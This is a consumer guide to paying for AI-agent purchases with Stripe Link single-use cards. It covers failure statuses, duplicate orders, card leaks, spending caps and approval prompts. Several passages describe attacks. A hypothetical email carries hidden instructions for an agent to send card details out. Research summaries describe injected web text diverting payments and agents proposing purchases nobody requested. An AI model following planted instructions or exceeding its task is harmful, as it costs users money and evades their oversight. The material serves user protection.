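On a bank statement, the purchase appears as "LINK*" followed by the merchant's name, or as the merchant's name alone, depending on the type of payment. It may stay pending for several days. According to Link, the merchant has up to seven days to capture an authorized payment. Once the merchant captures it, the payment completes and appears in the user's Link activity list. Otherwise, the authorization expires and the user pays nothing.

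The shop has to get its authorization within the card's 12-hour limit. The seven-day limit applies to collecting the money, so the shop can collect it after the card has stopped working. If the Bot orders the shoes on Monday and the shop charges customers when it ships, the shop can still collect its $140.60 on Friday.

Pre-orders and out-of-stock items could be a problem if the shop waits until shipping to collect payment. A shop that ships three weeks later would miss the seven-day window and couldn't charge the single-use card again, so it might cancel the order or ask for another card. Neither Stripe nor Link discusses this case, so buyers may want to check when the shop takes payment before approving a pre-order.

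### When the shop's website stops the Bot

Link tells users that an agent can shop on most websites but that some may block automated purchases. One common barrier is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. Other sites won't load, or they stop responding after too many requests.

A website may block an AI agent because of security measures, because its software mistakes the agent for a scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk), or because the site's owner decided to, according to Parvez's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026). Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for other businesses, now blocks AI agents by default on pages that carry ads, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026). This probably affects product research more than payment, because reviews and price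 comparisons often carry ads and checkout pages rarely do.

According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the Bot hands its computer to the user when it can't get past a CAPTCHA or when a site explicitly requires a human. The user should complete only the blocked step and then tell the Bot to continue. Because the problem is on the shop's website, it doesn't affect the Link spend request, and the Bot can continue with the same card as long as the card still works.

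Taking control of the Bot's computer may not help if the site has blocked that computer altogether, because the user would still be visiting the shop from it. Link suggests making the purchase without the agent or trying another retailer, which requires a new spend request.

*How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes how Stripe is trying to reduce these interruptions on its own checkout pages. Stripe advertises in *Agentic commerce* that browser agents using its new tools on those pages avoid a CAPTCHA 98% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to the ordinary card forms of other shops.

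### When the shop requires a login

Some shops require an account to check out. The Bot first tries any login the user has saved in Vault, then a connected password manager such as 1Password. If neither has the login, the Bot asks the user for it through a Secure Form. The user has to take over if the shop requires a passkey or a sign-in through another company's account.

Logins can take longer than the purchase. *I Sent Grok Bot to Buy My Gluten-Free Beer*, a blog post on debbie.codes, describes an order from Alcampo, a Spanish supermarket chain. The Bot compared shops, chose a mix of beers and put them in the cart, but then the site's login button didn't work. The blogger found it hard to control the Bot's computer from a phone and couldn't paste a password there. Pasting worked on a desktop computer, but the login button still didn't work, and the Bot got a blank page when it clicked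 it.

The supermarket required a new password because it had changed its security. After the reset, the blogger signed in and reserved a delivery time, but left the order open to add more groceries. The beer was still in the cart at the end of the blogger's write-up.

This purchase didn't involve Link, and a single shop with a stale password is little evidence of how often logins fail. But it shows why a user should sign in before the Bot sends a spend request, so that a slow login doesn't use up the approval window or the card's 12 hours. The blogger's trouble on the phone also matters for Link users, who may well approve a purchase on their phone and then have to take over the Bot's computer from the same phone.

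### When the bank or Link stops the payment

Link shows payment problems with the status "requires action" or "failed". "Requires action" can appear when the agent creates the request or later.

The user's bank may ask for a 3D Secure check, such as confirming the purchase in its app. Link provides the URL of a Stripe-hosted page where the user completes the check, and the original request then continues. If the user doesn't complete the check, they need a new request.

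A card verification check could also appear on the shop's own page. Stripe's categories for reporting a blocked purchase include a 3D Secure challenge, and xAI lists a bank's card verification among the steps for which the Bot hands its computer over to the user. The user would then have to complete the check on that computer before the Bot could continue.

A purchase still needs a new request if the funding method is declined or outdated, or if an identity check is required. Before starting a purchase, an agent can look up whether an identity check is outstanding, so the user doesn't approve a purchase that can't go through.

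A payment can also fail at the shop after the user's bank has agreed to reserve the money. Link's cards come from Stripe's Issuing service, where every purchase attempt triggers a separate, real-time authorization request. According to Stripe, the business that provides the card can decline that request because of its spending rules, signs of fraud or the type of merchant. Link doesn't publish the rules it applies, but such a refusal would explain why a purchase failed when the user's own card had enough money.

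The status "failed" is final. The Bot can look up a failure code and, if the card issuer declined the payment, the issuer's own code. The user should ask the Bot for these codes before approving another request, because it may fail for the same reason.

| Obstacle | How it shows | Can the same request continue? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | The Bot asks the user to take over | Yes, while the card works |
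| Site blocks the Bot entirely | Pages don't load or the shop refuses access | Only if the Bot regains access; another shop needs a new request |
| Forced login | The Bot asks for a login or hands over its computer | Yes, while the card works |
| 3D Secure check in Link | "Requires action", with a page for the check | Yes, if the user completes the check |
| Declined or outdated funding method | "Requires action", with a prompt to change or update it | No |
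| Identity verification | "Requires action", with a page for the check | No; the Bot asks again after the user finishes |
| Charge above the approved amount | "Requires action", with a need for fresh approval | No |
| Payment failure | "Failed", with a code | No |
| Card not used in time | "Expired" | No |

If a problem marked "requires action" needs a new request, Stripe tells agents to let the old one expire instead of canceling it. But after a failed price increase, the agent cancels the old request itself.

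### Telling a completed order from an approved request

Link warns that approval doesn't guarantee that the agent received the card details, or that the merchant received a payment or created an order.

The status of the request shows how far the payment has got. "Approved" means only that the card is available, "submitted" means the payment is in progress and will complete, and "succeeded" means it has completed. None of these statuses confirms that the shop has the right order. The best evidence of that is an order number in the shop's records or a confirmation email from the shop.

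The Bot's own report is less reliable because the Bot has to infer what happened from the web page. A 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer describes this problem for browser checkouts in general. After an agent clicks "Pay", a shop might show a clear confirmation, return to the basket without explanation or display a spinning icon indefinitely.

The blogger who tried to buy beer also asked the Bot to buy two jumbo rolls of paper towels on Amazon, and that purchase worked. The Bot gave an order number, and the blogger found Amazon's confirmation email. The Bot used an existing login and a gift card balance covered the price, so the purchase shows that Grok Bot can complete a checkout but doesn't test a Link card. Basenor's *Grok Bot Can Now Buy Things Online*, a post on a retailer's blog, mentions a working demonstration of the purchase feature that Whole Mars Catalog shared on 28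 August 2026, but one demonstration doesn't establish how often purchases work.

If the bank shows a pending charge of $140.60 but the user can't find an order, Link advises asking the merchant whether it has an order and a payment. If the merchant confirms that it has neither, the user should send that confirmation to Link Support, which can review the payment.

### How a second attempt can create a duplicate order

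If the page freezes after the Bot clicks "Place order" for the $140.60 shoes, the user may see no confirmation and tell the Bot to try again. If the first order went through, the Bot could create a second request, receive a second card and buy another pair, and the user would owe $281.20 in total.

Implexa's *shopify link checkout*, a third-party set of instructions for agents, warns that Shopify shops place the order as soon as the agent clicks "Pay now", even if the confirmation page loads late or never appears. It tells agents to check for an email before treating the purchase as failed.

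Single-use cards don't prevent duplicates of this kind, because each request gets its own card. An idempotency key doesn't prevent them either, because a new attempt would normally have a new key, and the shop doesn't use Link's key to compare orders.

Before trying again, the user should check the shop's order history, their email and the Link activity list. Email matters more for guest purchases, which may not appear in an account's order history. The preview of the Bot's computer shows clicks, typing and navigation, according to xAI's *Work with Grok Bot*, so someone watching can see whether the Bot pressed the final button.

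What to do next depends on the result:

- If the shop has an order, the user should tell the Bot to stop, even if the charge is still pending.
- If the request is "submitted", the payment is still in progress and the user should wait.
- If the request has "failed" and the shop has no order, the Bot can create a new one after the user has dealt with the cause.
- If the request is still "approved" and the shop has no order, Link advises contacting its support team before approving another request for the same purchase.

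In the last case, the Bot may also be able to finish the checkout with the card it already has. This is safer than requesting another card, because the same card can't pay again if the first payment went through. The user should still check that the basket contains only one pair of shoes.

The user can also end up with two orders by buying the shoes by hand while the Bot is still trying. Closing the app doesn't stop the Bot, so before buying by hand, the user should tell it to stop and to cancel the unused request.

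If no spend request appears in Link, Link recommends waiting a few minutes and trying once more. If that fails, Link's support team needs to know which agent the user has, the merchant, the amount, the approximate time and the exact error message. The user should never send the full card number.

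## What the single-use card limits if it leaks or is misused

After the user approves $140.60 for the running shoes, the single-use card number works until the Bot pays or the card's 12 hours run out. Someone who copies the number in that time can spend at most $140.60, normally in one payment. If they had the user's real card number instead, they could spend up to the credit limit or bank balance.

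The table gives the most the user could lose in each case, before any refund or dispute.

| What goes wrong | Single-use card | Real card number |
|---|---|---|
| The number leaks before the Bot pays | $140.60 | Whatever credit or money is available |
| The number leaks after the Bot pays | Nothing more, except through a forced charge | Whatever credit or money is available |
| The shop tries to charge again | Nothing more, except through a forced charge | Any further amount the bank accepts |
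| The shop tries to charge more | Nothing more if it asks the issuer first; no published maximum if it raises the amount when collecting | Any amount the bank accepts |
| A subscription renews | The first payment only, except through a forced charge | Every renewal until the user stops it |
| The user disconnects Grok Bot | Any payment the shop has already had authorized | No change, because the card still works |

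### How the card stops after one payment

Issuing, the Stripe service behind Link's cards, can cancel a card automatically after a set number of payments. According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, if the limit is one payment, the first approved authorization above $1 cancels the card, and Issuing declines all later requests. Declined attempts don't count toward the limit. Stripe doesn't specify whether Link uses this setting, but it tells developers that an agent can't use a Link card twice.

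Many shops test a card by authorizing $1 or less and never collecting the money. Issuing allows one such test on a single-use card without canceling the card, so a shop can run the test and then charge the $140.60.

If a thief gets the number before the Bot pays and spends $20 at another shop, that payment cancels the card. The thief can't spend the remaining $120.60, but the Bot can't buy the shoes either. An unexplained decline reported by the Bot may be the user's first sign of the theft, so it is a good reason to check Link's activity list before approving another request.

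A user who learns of the leak while the card number still works can disconnect Grok Bot in Link, which makes its unused cards expire. The Bot can also cancel an approved request, which presumably disables the card too.

The one-payment rule can also block legitimate charges. If a shop ships an order in two parcels and requests a separate authorization for each, the card would pay for the first parcel and fail on the second.

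### Charges that can still get through

A merchant can sometimes charge a card without first asking the issuer for authorization, which is known as a force post. Stripe says card network rules require Stripe Issuing to process these charges even if the card is already canceled. In Stripe's example, a single-use card is canceled after an approved $15 charge, but a forced $5 charge still goes through.

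Stripe doesn't state a maximum for forced charges. Making one requires a merchant's access to the payment system, so a thief who has only the card number can't do it from a shop's ordinary checkout page. The greater risk is a dishonest merchant or a merchant's mistake.

A merchant can also collect more than the issuer authorized. Stripe gives the example of a $75 authorization that becomes a $92 charge, which could happen because of a restaurant tip or a processing error. Link hasn't said publicly whether it would block the excess before it reached the user's own card or account, but it tells users to contact support if they pay more than they approved.

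### Subscriptions, free trials and disconnecting

A subscription renewal is a new charge, so the card that paid for the first month normally can't pay for the second. With a free trial, the merchant may test the card for $1 or less without collecting anything. That leaves the card unused, but it will expire long before a seven-day trial ends, which protects the user from a charge at that point.

Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) warn that disconnecting an agent may not stop recurring payments the user has already approved. The warning probably appears because the terms cover every way an agent can pay through Link, including the Link Pay Token, which lets an agent pay on a supported Stripe checkout page without a card number. Stripe's sample request for that token sets up a subscription. SpaceXAI hasn't documented whether Grok Bot uses these tokens, so a user who wants to end a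 subscription should cancel it with the seller.

The terms also say that disconnecting doesn't affect transactions that are already approved or completed. This appears to conflict with Link's help page, which says existing cards expire when you disconnect. Most likely, an unused card stops working, but a payment that has already been authorized still goes through.

### What the agent knows about the user's card

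The agent receives the single-use card's number and security code. Link tells users that their payment details "are never shared with the agent or merchants", which is true of the funding method's full number but not of the single-use card's details. Stripe is more precise in its Muse announcement, where it says the agent never sees the user's "underlying payment details".

According to Stripe's terms, Link may also share with the agent the names of the user's saved cards and bank accounts, the last four digits of their numbers, and the billing address. Four digits aren't enough to make a purchase, but a scammer could use them to impersonate the user's bank. The agent keeps any personal data it has already received after the user disconnects it.

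### Whether the card works only at the named merchant

At the launch, Hill wrote that an agent's payment credential "can be scoped with controls like amount, currency, and merchant". But the notes for Stripe's command-line tool say the card "works anywhere".

The two statements are compatible because the notes describe which shops can accept a Link card in general, whereas Hill describes a restriction that Stripe can put on a particular credential. The notes also explain that the card isn't limited to sellers that accept Link or use Stripe. The copy of the agent instructions on browse.sh leaves out that explanation, which makes the claim sound broader.

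Link could use Stripe Issuing to restrict a card to one merchant, because a business that issues cards can check the merchant's name at each payment attempt. In Stripe's example, the payment request includes the merchant's name, category, city and country. The business has two seconds by default to approve or decline the payment before Stripe applies the card's standard rules.

Neither Stripe nor Link documents that Link checks whether a charge comes from the merchant named in the spend request. Stripe's list of problems that can make a spend request unusable includes a charge above the approved amount but not a charge from the wrong merchant. A strict check would also be hard to run, because Link has only the name and web address the agent typed, and many shops take payments under a different name. Stripe describes the cards it issues to Muse as "scoped to the approved purchase", but that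 may refer only to the amount.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that Link's cards are locked to the named merchant. The safest assumption is that a leaked number works at any shop that takes cards, up to the approved amount. Stripe's terms allow it to decline payments it believes are fraudulent, so it might block a thief's purchase.

A merchant lock would also help if a fake shop fooled the Bot. If the Bot named the real shop in its request but entered the card on the fake site, Link could detect that a different merchant was charging the card. Without the lock, the fake shop could take the full $140.60.

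### How card numbers get into transcripts and logs

An agent that uses Stripe's command-line tool gets its card by running a command. If the command requests the full details, the tool prints the card number, security code and billing address as text, which the agent's software normally passes to the AI model. The card number may then remain in the saved conversation and in debugging logs.

Stripe's remedy is to write the details to a file:

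1. The agent asks for the card and names an output file.
2. The tool creates the file with permissions that let only the computer account that owns it read or change it. If a file with that name already exists, the tool stops unless the agent tells it to overwrite.
3. The tool prints only the card's brand, last four digits, expiry date and the location of the file.
4. Other software can then read the file and fill in the checkout form without showing the number to the model.

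The file also needs protection because any program running under the same computer account can read it, and so can the agent. The card number is nearly useless after the purchase, but the billing address in the file is probably the user's home address, which remains sensitive.

Grok Bot might not use the command-line tool. xAI's *Grok Bot security* lists Stripe Link as a connected app, and the model receives the results that connected apps return. If a result contains the card details, the model would receive them unless SpaceXAI removes them first.

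Grok Bot's AI model providers don't keep prompts or outputs when Cursor's Privacy Mode is on, although they may keep material that their safety systems flag. Enterprise customers can have Cursor record their Bots' actions for 90 days, but this is off by default.

Another SpaceXAI product, the coding assistant Grok Build, sent entire code repositories from users' computers to the company's cloud storage, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI said it would delete the data, but developers whose repositories held passwords or access keys might still have to replace them.

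### One cloud computer for all of a user's Bots

Cursor gives each Grok Bot user a separate virtual machine with its own operating system kernel and memory, so one user can't reach another's computer. A user's own Bots aren't separated this way, so SpaceXAI warns against treating them as a "security boundary", a barrier that would contain the damage if one Bot went wrong.

Suppose a user has one Bot for shopping and another for reading email. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to find card details on the computer and send them to a website. If the email Bot follows those instructions, it could read a card file that the shopping Bot left behind.

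Grok Bot has some defenses against this. SpaceXAI says Auto Review doesn't treat text in an email or on a web page as a request from the user. But Auto Review is itself an AI model and, xAI acknowledges, doesn't review every side effect. Only Enterprise administrators can limit which websites the cloud computer can send data to.

The Bot's files and browser sessions also stay on the computer's disk between tasks, even after hibernation or an ordinary reset. SpaceXAI advises users to remove sensitive temporary files after finishing a task, and a user can ask the Bot to do this after each purchase.

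Installing Stripe's command-line tool on the Bot's computer adds another risk, because the tool stores its Link sign-in in a file there. A thief who copied that sign-in couldn't approve a purchase, but could send spend requests and might be able to get the card details after the user approved a genuine request. The built-in Link connection avoids keeping this sign-in on the shared computer.

The apps and files that an owner adds to a Team Bot work in every teammate's chat, so connecting Link to a Team Bot might let teammates send spend requests to the owner. The owner would still have to approve them.

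### Spending caps

In May 2026, the notes for Stripe's command-line tool set a maximum of $500 per spend request. The current documentation instead describes separate limits per transaction, per day and per 30-day period. Stripe's system can also show a limit as unlimited.

Stripe doesn't publish standard limits. According to Link, the limit can depend on the user's purchase behavior and the agent they use, so a Grok Bot user may have a different limit from someone who shops with Muse. A $12,600 purchase went through Link on Black Friday 2026, so some limits are now far above the original $500.

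Link's help page also says that the limit resets daily and that users can't raise it. That seems to describe only the daily limit. If a user had a daily limit of $1,000 and a 30-day limit of $3,000, spending the maximum for three days would reach the 30-day limit, and the user couldn't spend more on the fourth day even though the daily limit had reset.

These caps do little to limit the loss from a single leaked card, because the approved amount already does that. They matter more if a Bot makes a series of bad purchases and the user approves them all. They could matter even more if Grok Bot offers Link's option to approve a budget in advance. Link creates a new card number for every purchase, so one leaked number shouldn't expose the whole budget. But a Bot that followed a scammer's instructions might be able to spend all of it.

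## Whether approving each charge catches a wrong purchase

The approval step gives the user good control over how much Grok Bot spends, because Link won't let it spend more than the user has approved, but weaker control over what it buys. The user can catch a wrong item only if the approval screen matches the shop's checkout page and they read it.

### Who writes the approval text

For a card purchase, the Bot writes the merchant's name, the web address and the description that the user reads. Stripe tells an agent to leave out the merchant's name and web address if it pays with a Link Pay Token or with a Shared Payment Token, which it gives to a merchant's software instead of a card number. In both cases, Link identifies the seller itself. With a Link Pay Token, the agent copies the merchant's Stripe account number from the checkout page so Link can look up who owns the account.

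That should make it harder for a fake shop to pass as a real one, but it doesn't help catch a wrong item. The agent still writes the description, which can be vague. Stripe's sample description for a Link Pay Token refers to a subscription from a checkout page the agent has inspected, but doesn't include the name of the service or the seller.

The description also includes the agent's reason for the purchase, so the agent argues for its own choice, and people can be easy to persuade. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which an AI assistant that actively promoted sponsored e-books got substantially more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. Grok Bot may have no sponsored products to promote, but a convincing reason on the approval screen still isn't evidence that it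 chose well.

### The right amount for the wrong shoes

Suppose a user asks for waterproof trail running shoes in size 8. The shop sells a waterproof version and an ordinary version, both for $120. The Bot selects the waterproof version, but when it picks the size, the page switches back to the ordinary one and the Bot doesn't notice. With $11 for shipping, the total is $131.

The spend request shows the shop, a price of $131 and a description of one pair of "waterproof trail running shoes, size 8". The user can check the shop, price, quantity and size, and all are correct. If the waterproof and non-waterproof versions look alike, a picture won't help either. The user approves the request and receives shoes that aren't waterproof.

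Reading the request more carefully wouldn't have prevented the wrong purchase, because the Bot wrote the request and repeated its mistake about what was in the basket. Before the order, only the shop's own pages showed that the basket held the ordinary version, and the user would have had to look at them on the Bot's computer.

Approval works better if the Bot detects that the item differs from what the user asked for. If the waterproof version is sold out in size 8 and the Bot substitutes the ordinary one, an honest description will mention the substitution, and an attentive user can deny the request. Even if the description only leaves out the word "waterproof", the user could still notice that it's missing.

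The Bot can also buy exactly what it described and still choose badly. For example, an equally good pair of shoes might have cost $15 less. The user is unlikely to learn this from the spend request, which has no field for products the agent rejected. Stripe's sample request for running shoes mentions a comparison of three options but doesn't name the other two.

### How AI agents choose between products

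Sales language can make an AI agent pay more for the same thing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed AI models two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One product's description had an extra sentence, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, to find the price at which the model recommended it only half the time.

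Six of the tested cues each won at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but they differed in strength. The extra cost needed to cancel them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $26 on a $120 pair of shoes if shoes work the same way. One of the stronger cues was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the rival product's description stated the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

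The main results cover 113,472 trials with seven older models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Haiku, Amazon's Nova Micro, and two Llama models. Choosing a best-seller isn't always a mistake, since popularity can indicate quality. But a user who sees only the chosen product can't judge whether its popularity was worth the extra money.

Real shopping requests are also more complicated than a choice between two headphones. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), agents could take up to 100 steps to work out what a shopper wanted, check the evidence and choose a product. Their performance dropped from 51.8% to 27.2% as the number of unstated requirements grew. Models that chose early almost always finished the task but were no better at meeting the unstated requirements, so an agent that reaches the checkout quickly may just have stopped looking.

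*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) found similar haste in a simulated market where customers' AI agents dealt with those of restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The rate sometimes reached 100% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests also included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

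When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the value that customers got from their purchases fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Grok Bot doesn't usually wait for shops to send it competing offers, so the first-offer result may not apply to it directly. The search-results finding seems more relevant, because online shops often show long lists of products.

In the experiment closest to Grok Bot's situation, an agent looked at a shop's web page and put something in the cart. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop with eight products on a page, in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each. The table shows how such changes affected a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

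| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A product's position on the page also had a large effect on whether agents picked it. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 picked products in the first column more often, but in Microsoft's market, listing a business first had little effect on its choices. This may be because agents in that market used the list to decide whom to contact, while agents in the mock shop bought straight from the page.

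Some of the mistakes were basic. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product rated 0.1 stars higher 28.7% of the time. The newest models almost never made a mistake when they were given a specific budget, color or brand.

This suggests that users should state their preferences before the Bot starts shopping. Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect, but telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick badge. A user who wants the cheapest suitable pair of shoes should say so.

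Sellers can exploit the same tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The new description significantly raised the product's share of sales in a quarter of the tests, in one case by 23.6 percentage points, and made no significant difference in the rest.

### Misleading text on web pages

Some web pages contain text meant to take control of an AI agent. In Microsoft's simulated market, such text had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It often diverted every payment to the attacker when the buyer was GPT-4o or one of two smaller open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts but was vulnerable to the strongest ones in the restaurant market.

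The results range from almost never to almost always, which is too wide to predict much about Grok Bot, especially since these agents weren't browsing real shops. But the model clearly matters, and the user can't tell from an approval screen how well the Bot's current model resists.

Approval can stop an attack that leads to a strange shop or a suspicious price, but it is less useful when the final request looks normal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

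A web page might falsely convince the Bot that the manufacturer has recalled the shoes the user wanted. The Bot could then ask to buy another pair, at a fair price from a real shop, and give the recall as its reason. The user would have to look up the recall to find out that it never happened.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much the design of a prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, in email, documents and procurement. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

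| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

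Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last design did better than the plain log, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Link's approval screen shows the amount, the merchant and sometimes the individual items, which is more detail than the shortest of these prompts gave. But Link's request has no separate field for the user's original instructions. The two most effective prompts also used an independent record of what the agent had done, whereas for card purchases Link relies on the agent's own description. A Grok Bot user can partly make up for these gaps by rereading their instructions in the chat before approving.

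People also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action still approved 40% of those seven on average. About a third of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, and slightly more approved $12 of travel insurance.

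The online shopping equivalent is an extended warranty or a shoe-care kit that the Bot adds to the basket. Such extras are easy to accept because they seem useful and cost little compared with the main purchase.

Yan's results offer little evidence that people approve unwanted actions because they see too many prompts. In another group, an automated reviewer handled the routine actions and passed on only ten, including all seven unwanted ones. Those participants saw far fewer prompts, yet they approved 46% of the unwanted actions. Each session lasted only about 11 minutes, so the experiment couldn't show what happens after months of approvals.

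Software developers have more experience with approving AI agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts that didn't explain what the action would do played a part in 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that users may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and not necessarily because they trust the agent.

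Few people buy hundreds of things in a session, so Link users should have less reason to stop reading approval requests. The passkey check also interrupts them in a way that an "Allow" button doesn't. But people unlock their phones with a face or fingerprint out of habit, and someone who has approved 30 correct purchases may not look closely at the next one.

### How far the results apply to Grok Bot

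None of these experiments tested Grok Bot or Link, and the shopping experiments used models that are now old. Grok Bot also uses more than one model, so even a good test of one wouldn't cover every purchase. Choices can change a lot even between versions of the same model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top, and the products it favored changed too.

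The percentages are therefore poor estimates for Grok Bot. Newer models probably miss fewer obvious bargains, since error rates in the mock shop fell with newer releases. Preferences for certain positions and badges may last longer, because they appeared in all three main models and persisted when a plain list of product data replaced the web page.

The findings about people depend less on the AI model. Users spending real money might be more careful than volunteers in a simulation. But half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, and people who rarely see a bad request may be less alert. Approval will probably catch many wrong shops and surprising totals, some unwanted extras, and very few mistakes that the Bot hasn't detected.

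### Approving a budget in advance

A user could approve a total and let the Bot spend it, instead of approving every purchase. When Stripe launched the wallet in April 2026, Hill wrote that users had to review each request, but that Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval. Link now advertises budgets on the same page that lists Grok Bot.

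It is unclear whether Grok Bot users can set a budget today. In late November, Link's help page still listed biometric approval as a requirement for each purchase, and Stripe's overview for developers described only the approval of specific purchases. Neither company explains how to set a budget, how long it lasts or which agents can use it. Grok Bot users can count on approving each purchase, but a budget is best treated as unavailable unless Link offers them the option.

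The underlying technology, Stripe's Issuing service, already lets businesses limit in advance how much an agent's card can spend, where and how often. In Stripe's example, a travel agent's card works at airlines and hotels but not at restaurants or shops. A consumer budget could have similar limits, but Link hasn't announced any.

Without a budget, each repeat purchase needs a new approval. A Bot could prepare the same order of dog food every month, but the user would have to approve each order before the request expired.

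Approving a purchase in advance is difficult because the card lasts only 12 hours. Suppose a user wants a pair of $120 shoes only if the price drops below $100. They can't approve the purchase now and leave the Bot to wait for a sale. If the price drops at 3 a.m., the Bot can request approval, but the request will probably expire while the user is asleep. Approving a budget instead of each purchase would let the Bot buy the shoes immediately, but it would also let the Bot buy from a fake shop that advertised them for $95.

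### Ten approvals of $20 or one budget of $200

Suppose the Bot makes ten purchases of $20 each, and the user can either approve each one or approve a $200 budget at the start. Suppose also that the budget has no limit per purchase and that the Bot doesn't ask again until the money runs out.

| | Ten approvals of $20 | One budget of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to answer | 10 | 1 |
| Time spent answering, at 8 seconds each | 80 seconds | 8 seconds, plus setup |
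| Most the user can lose before the next prompt | $20 | $200 |
| Most the user can lose if they approve everything unread | $200 | $200 |
| Average loss if all ten purchases are wrong and the user approves 32% of them | About $65 | $200 |

The eight seconds per approval come from Yan's experiment, in which people who were asked to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts. The 32% is the share of those people who approved the lounge pass. Neither number comes from Link users, but they show the scale of the trade-off. Separate approvals take about a minute longer and, in this example, prevent about $135 of bad spending.

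The $200 budget looks less risky if the Bot keeps making the same mistake. If it orders one $20 item a day and the first parcel arrives on the fourth day, the user can notice the problem after spending $60 or $80. Separate approvals might not catch the mistake any sooner if it never shows in the purchase description. The full $200 is at risk mainly when the Bot spends quickly or when nobody checks the deliveries, for example because the purchases are digital.

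Separate approvals make the most sense for things the user hasn't bought before, because the shop may be unfamiliar and the details matter. Approving one prompt for a $131 pair of shoes isn't much work. Separate approvals also give the user a chance to stop a Bot that has followed instructions from a malicious web page.

A budget suits small, regular purchases from a shop the user already knows. The user is unlikely to look closely at the tenth approval prompt for the same dog food, and if they miss a prompt, the dog food might not arrive. With a budget, they decide once, when they are thinking about the limit.

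People may not want to make that decision, though. One group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules for actions such as spending money, and 31 of 35 people chose to have the agent ask before each purchase. When it asked, 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass, a larger share than among people who had no rules. They might have done better with a firm rule, such as "never buy extras".

A good budget would therefore need other limits besides a total. For the dog food, the user might allow up to $25 per order at one named shop, once a month, for six months. The Bot could then spend at most $150 before the user had to decide again, and no more than $25 on any single mistake. The rule would exclude a fake shop or an unrequested lounge pass even if the user never saw a prompt, but it wouldn't stop the Bot from ordering the wrong flavor.

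## Refunds, disputes and who bears a loss

Some bad purchases get through approval, and who pays for them depends on what went wrong. Link may refund a faulty charge, and the merchant handles returns and faulty goods. If Grok Bot chose the wrong product, Link won't refund it, so the user has to rely on the merchant's return policy or on a promise from Musk that SpaceX will repay the loss.

### Whom to contact, and in what order

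Link sorts problems by cause. For Grok Bot users, the "agent platform" it refers to is SpaceXAI.

| What went wrong | First contact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The payment | Link Support | Duplicate charge, charge above the approved amount, charge after disconnecting, missing refund |
| The goods or delivery | The merchant | Parcel never arrives, item is damaged, shop ships the wrong item |
| The agent's behavior | SpaceXAI | Bot picks the wrong product or stops responding |

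It isn't always obvious which row applies. If the wrong shoes arrive, either the Bot ordered them or the shop packed the wrong box, and the order confirmation shows which. The agent can give the shop a different email address from the one in Link, so the confirmation may be in another inbox. The shop's record is better evidence than Link's log of the agent's actions, because Link has no access to the order itself and Stripe warns that agents may put inaccurate information in a user's transaction history.

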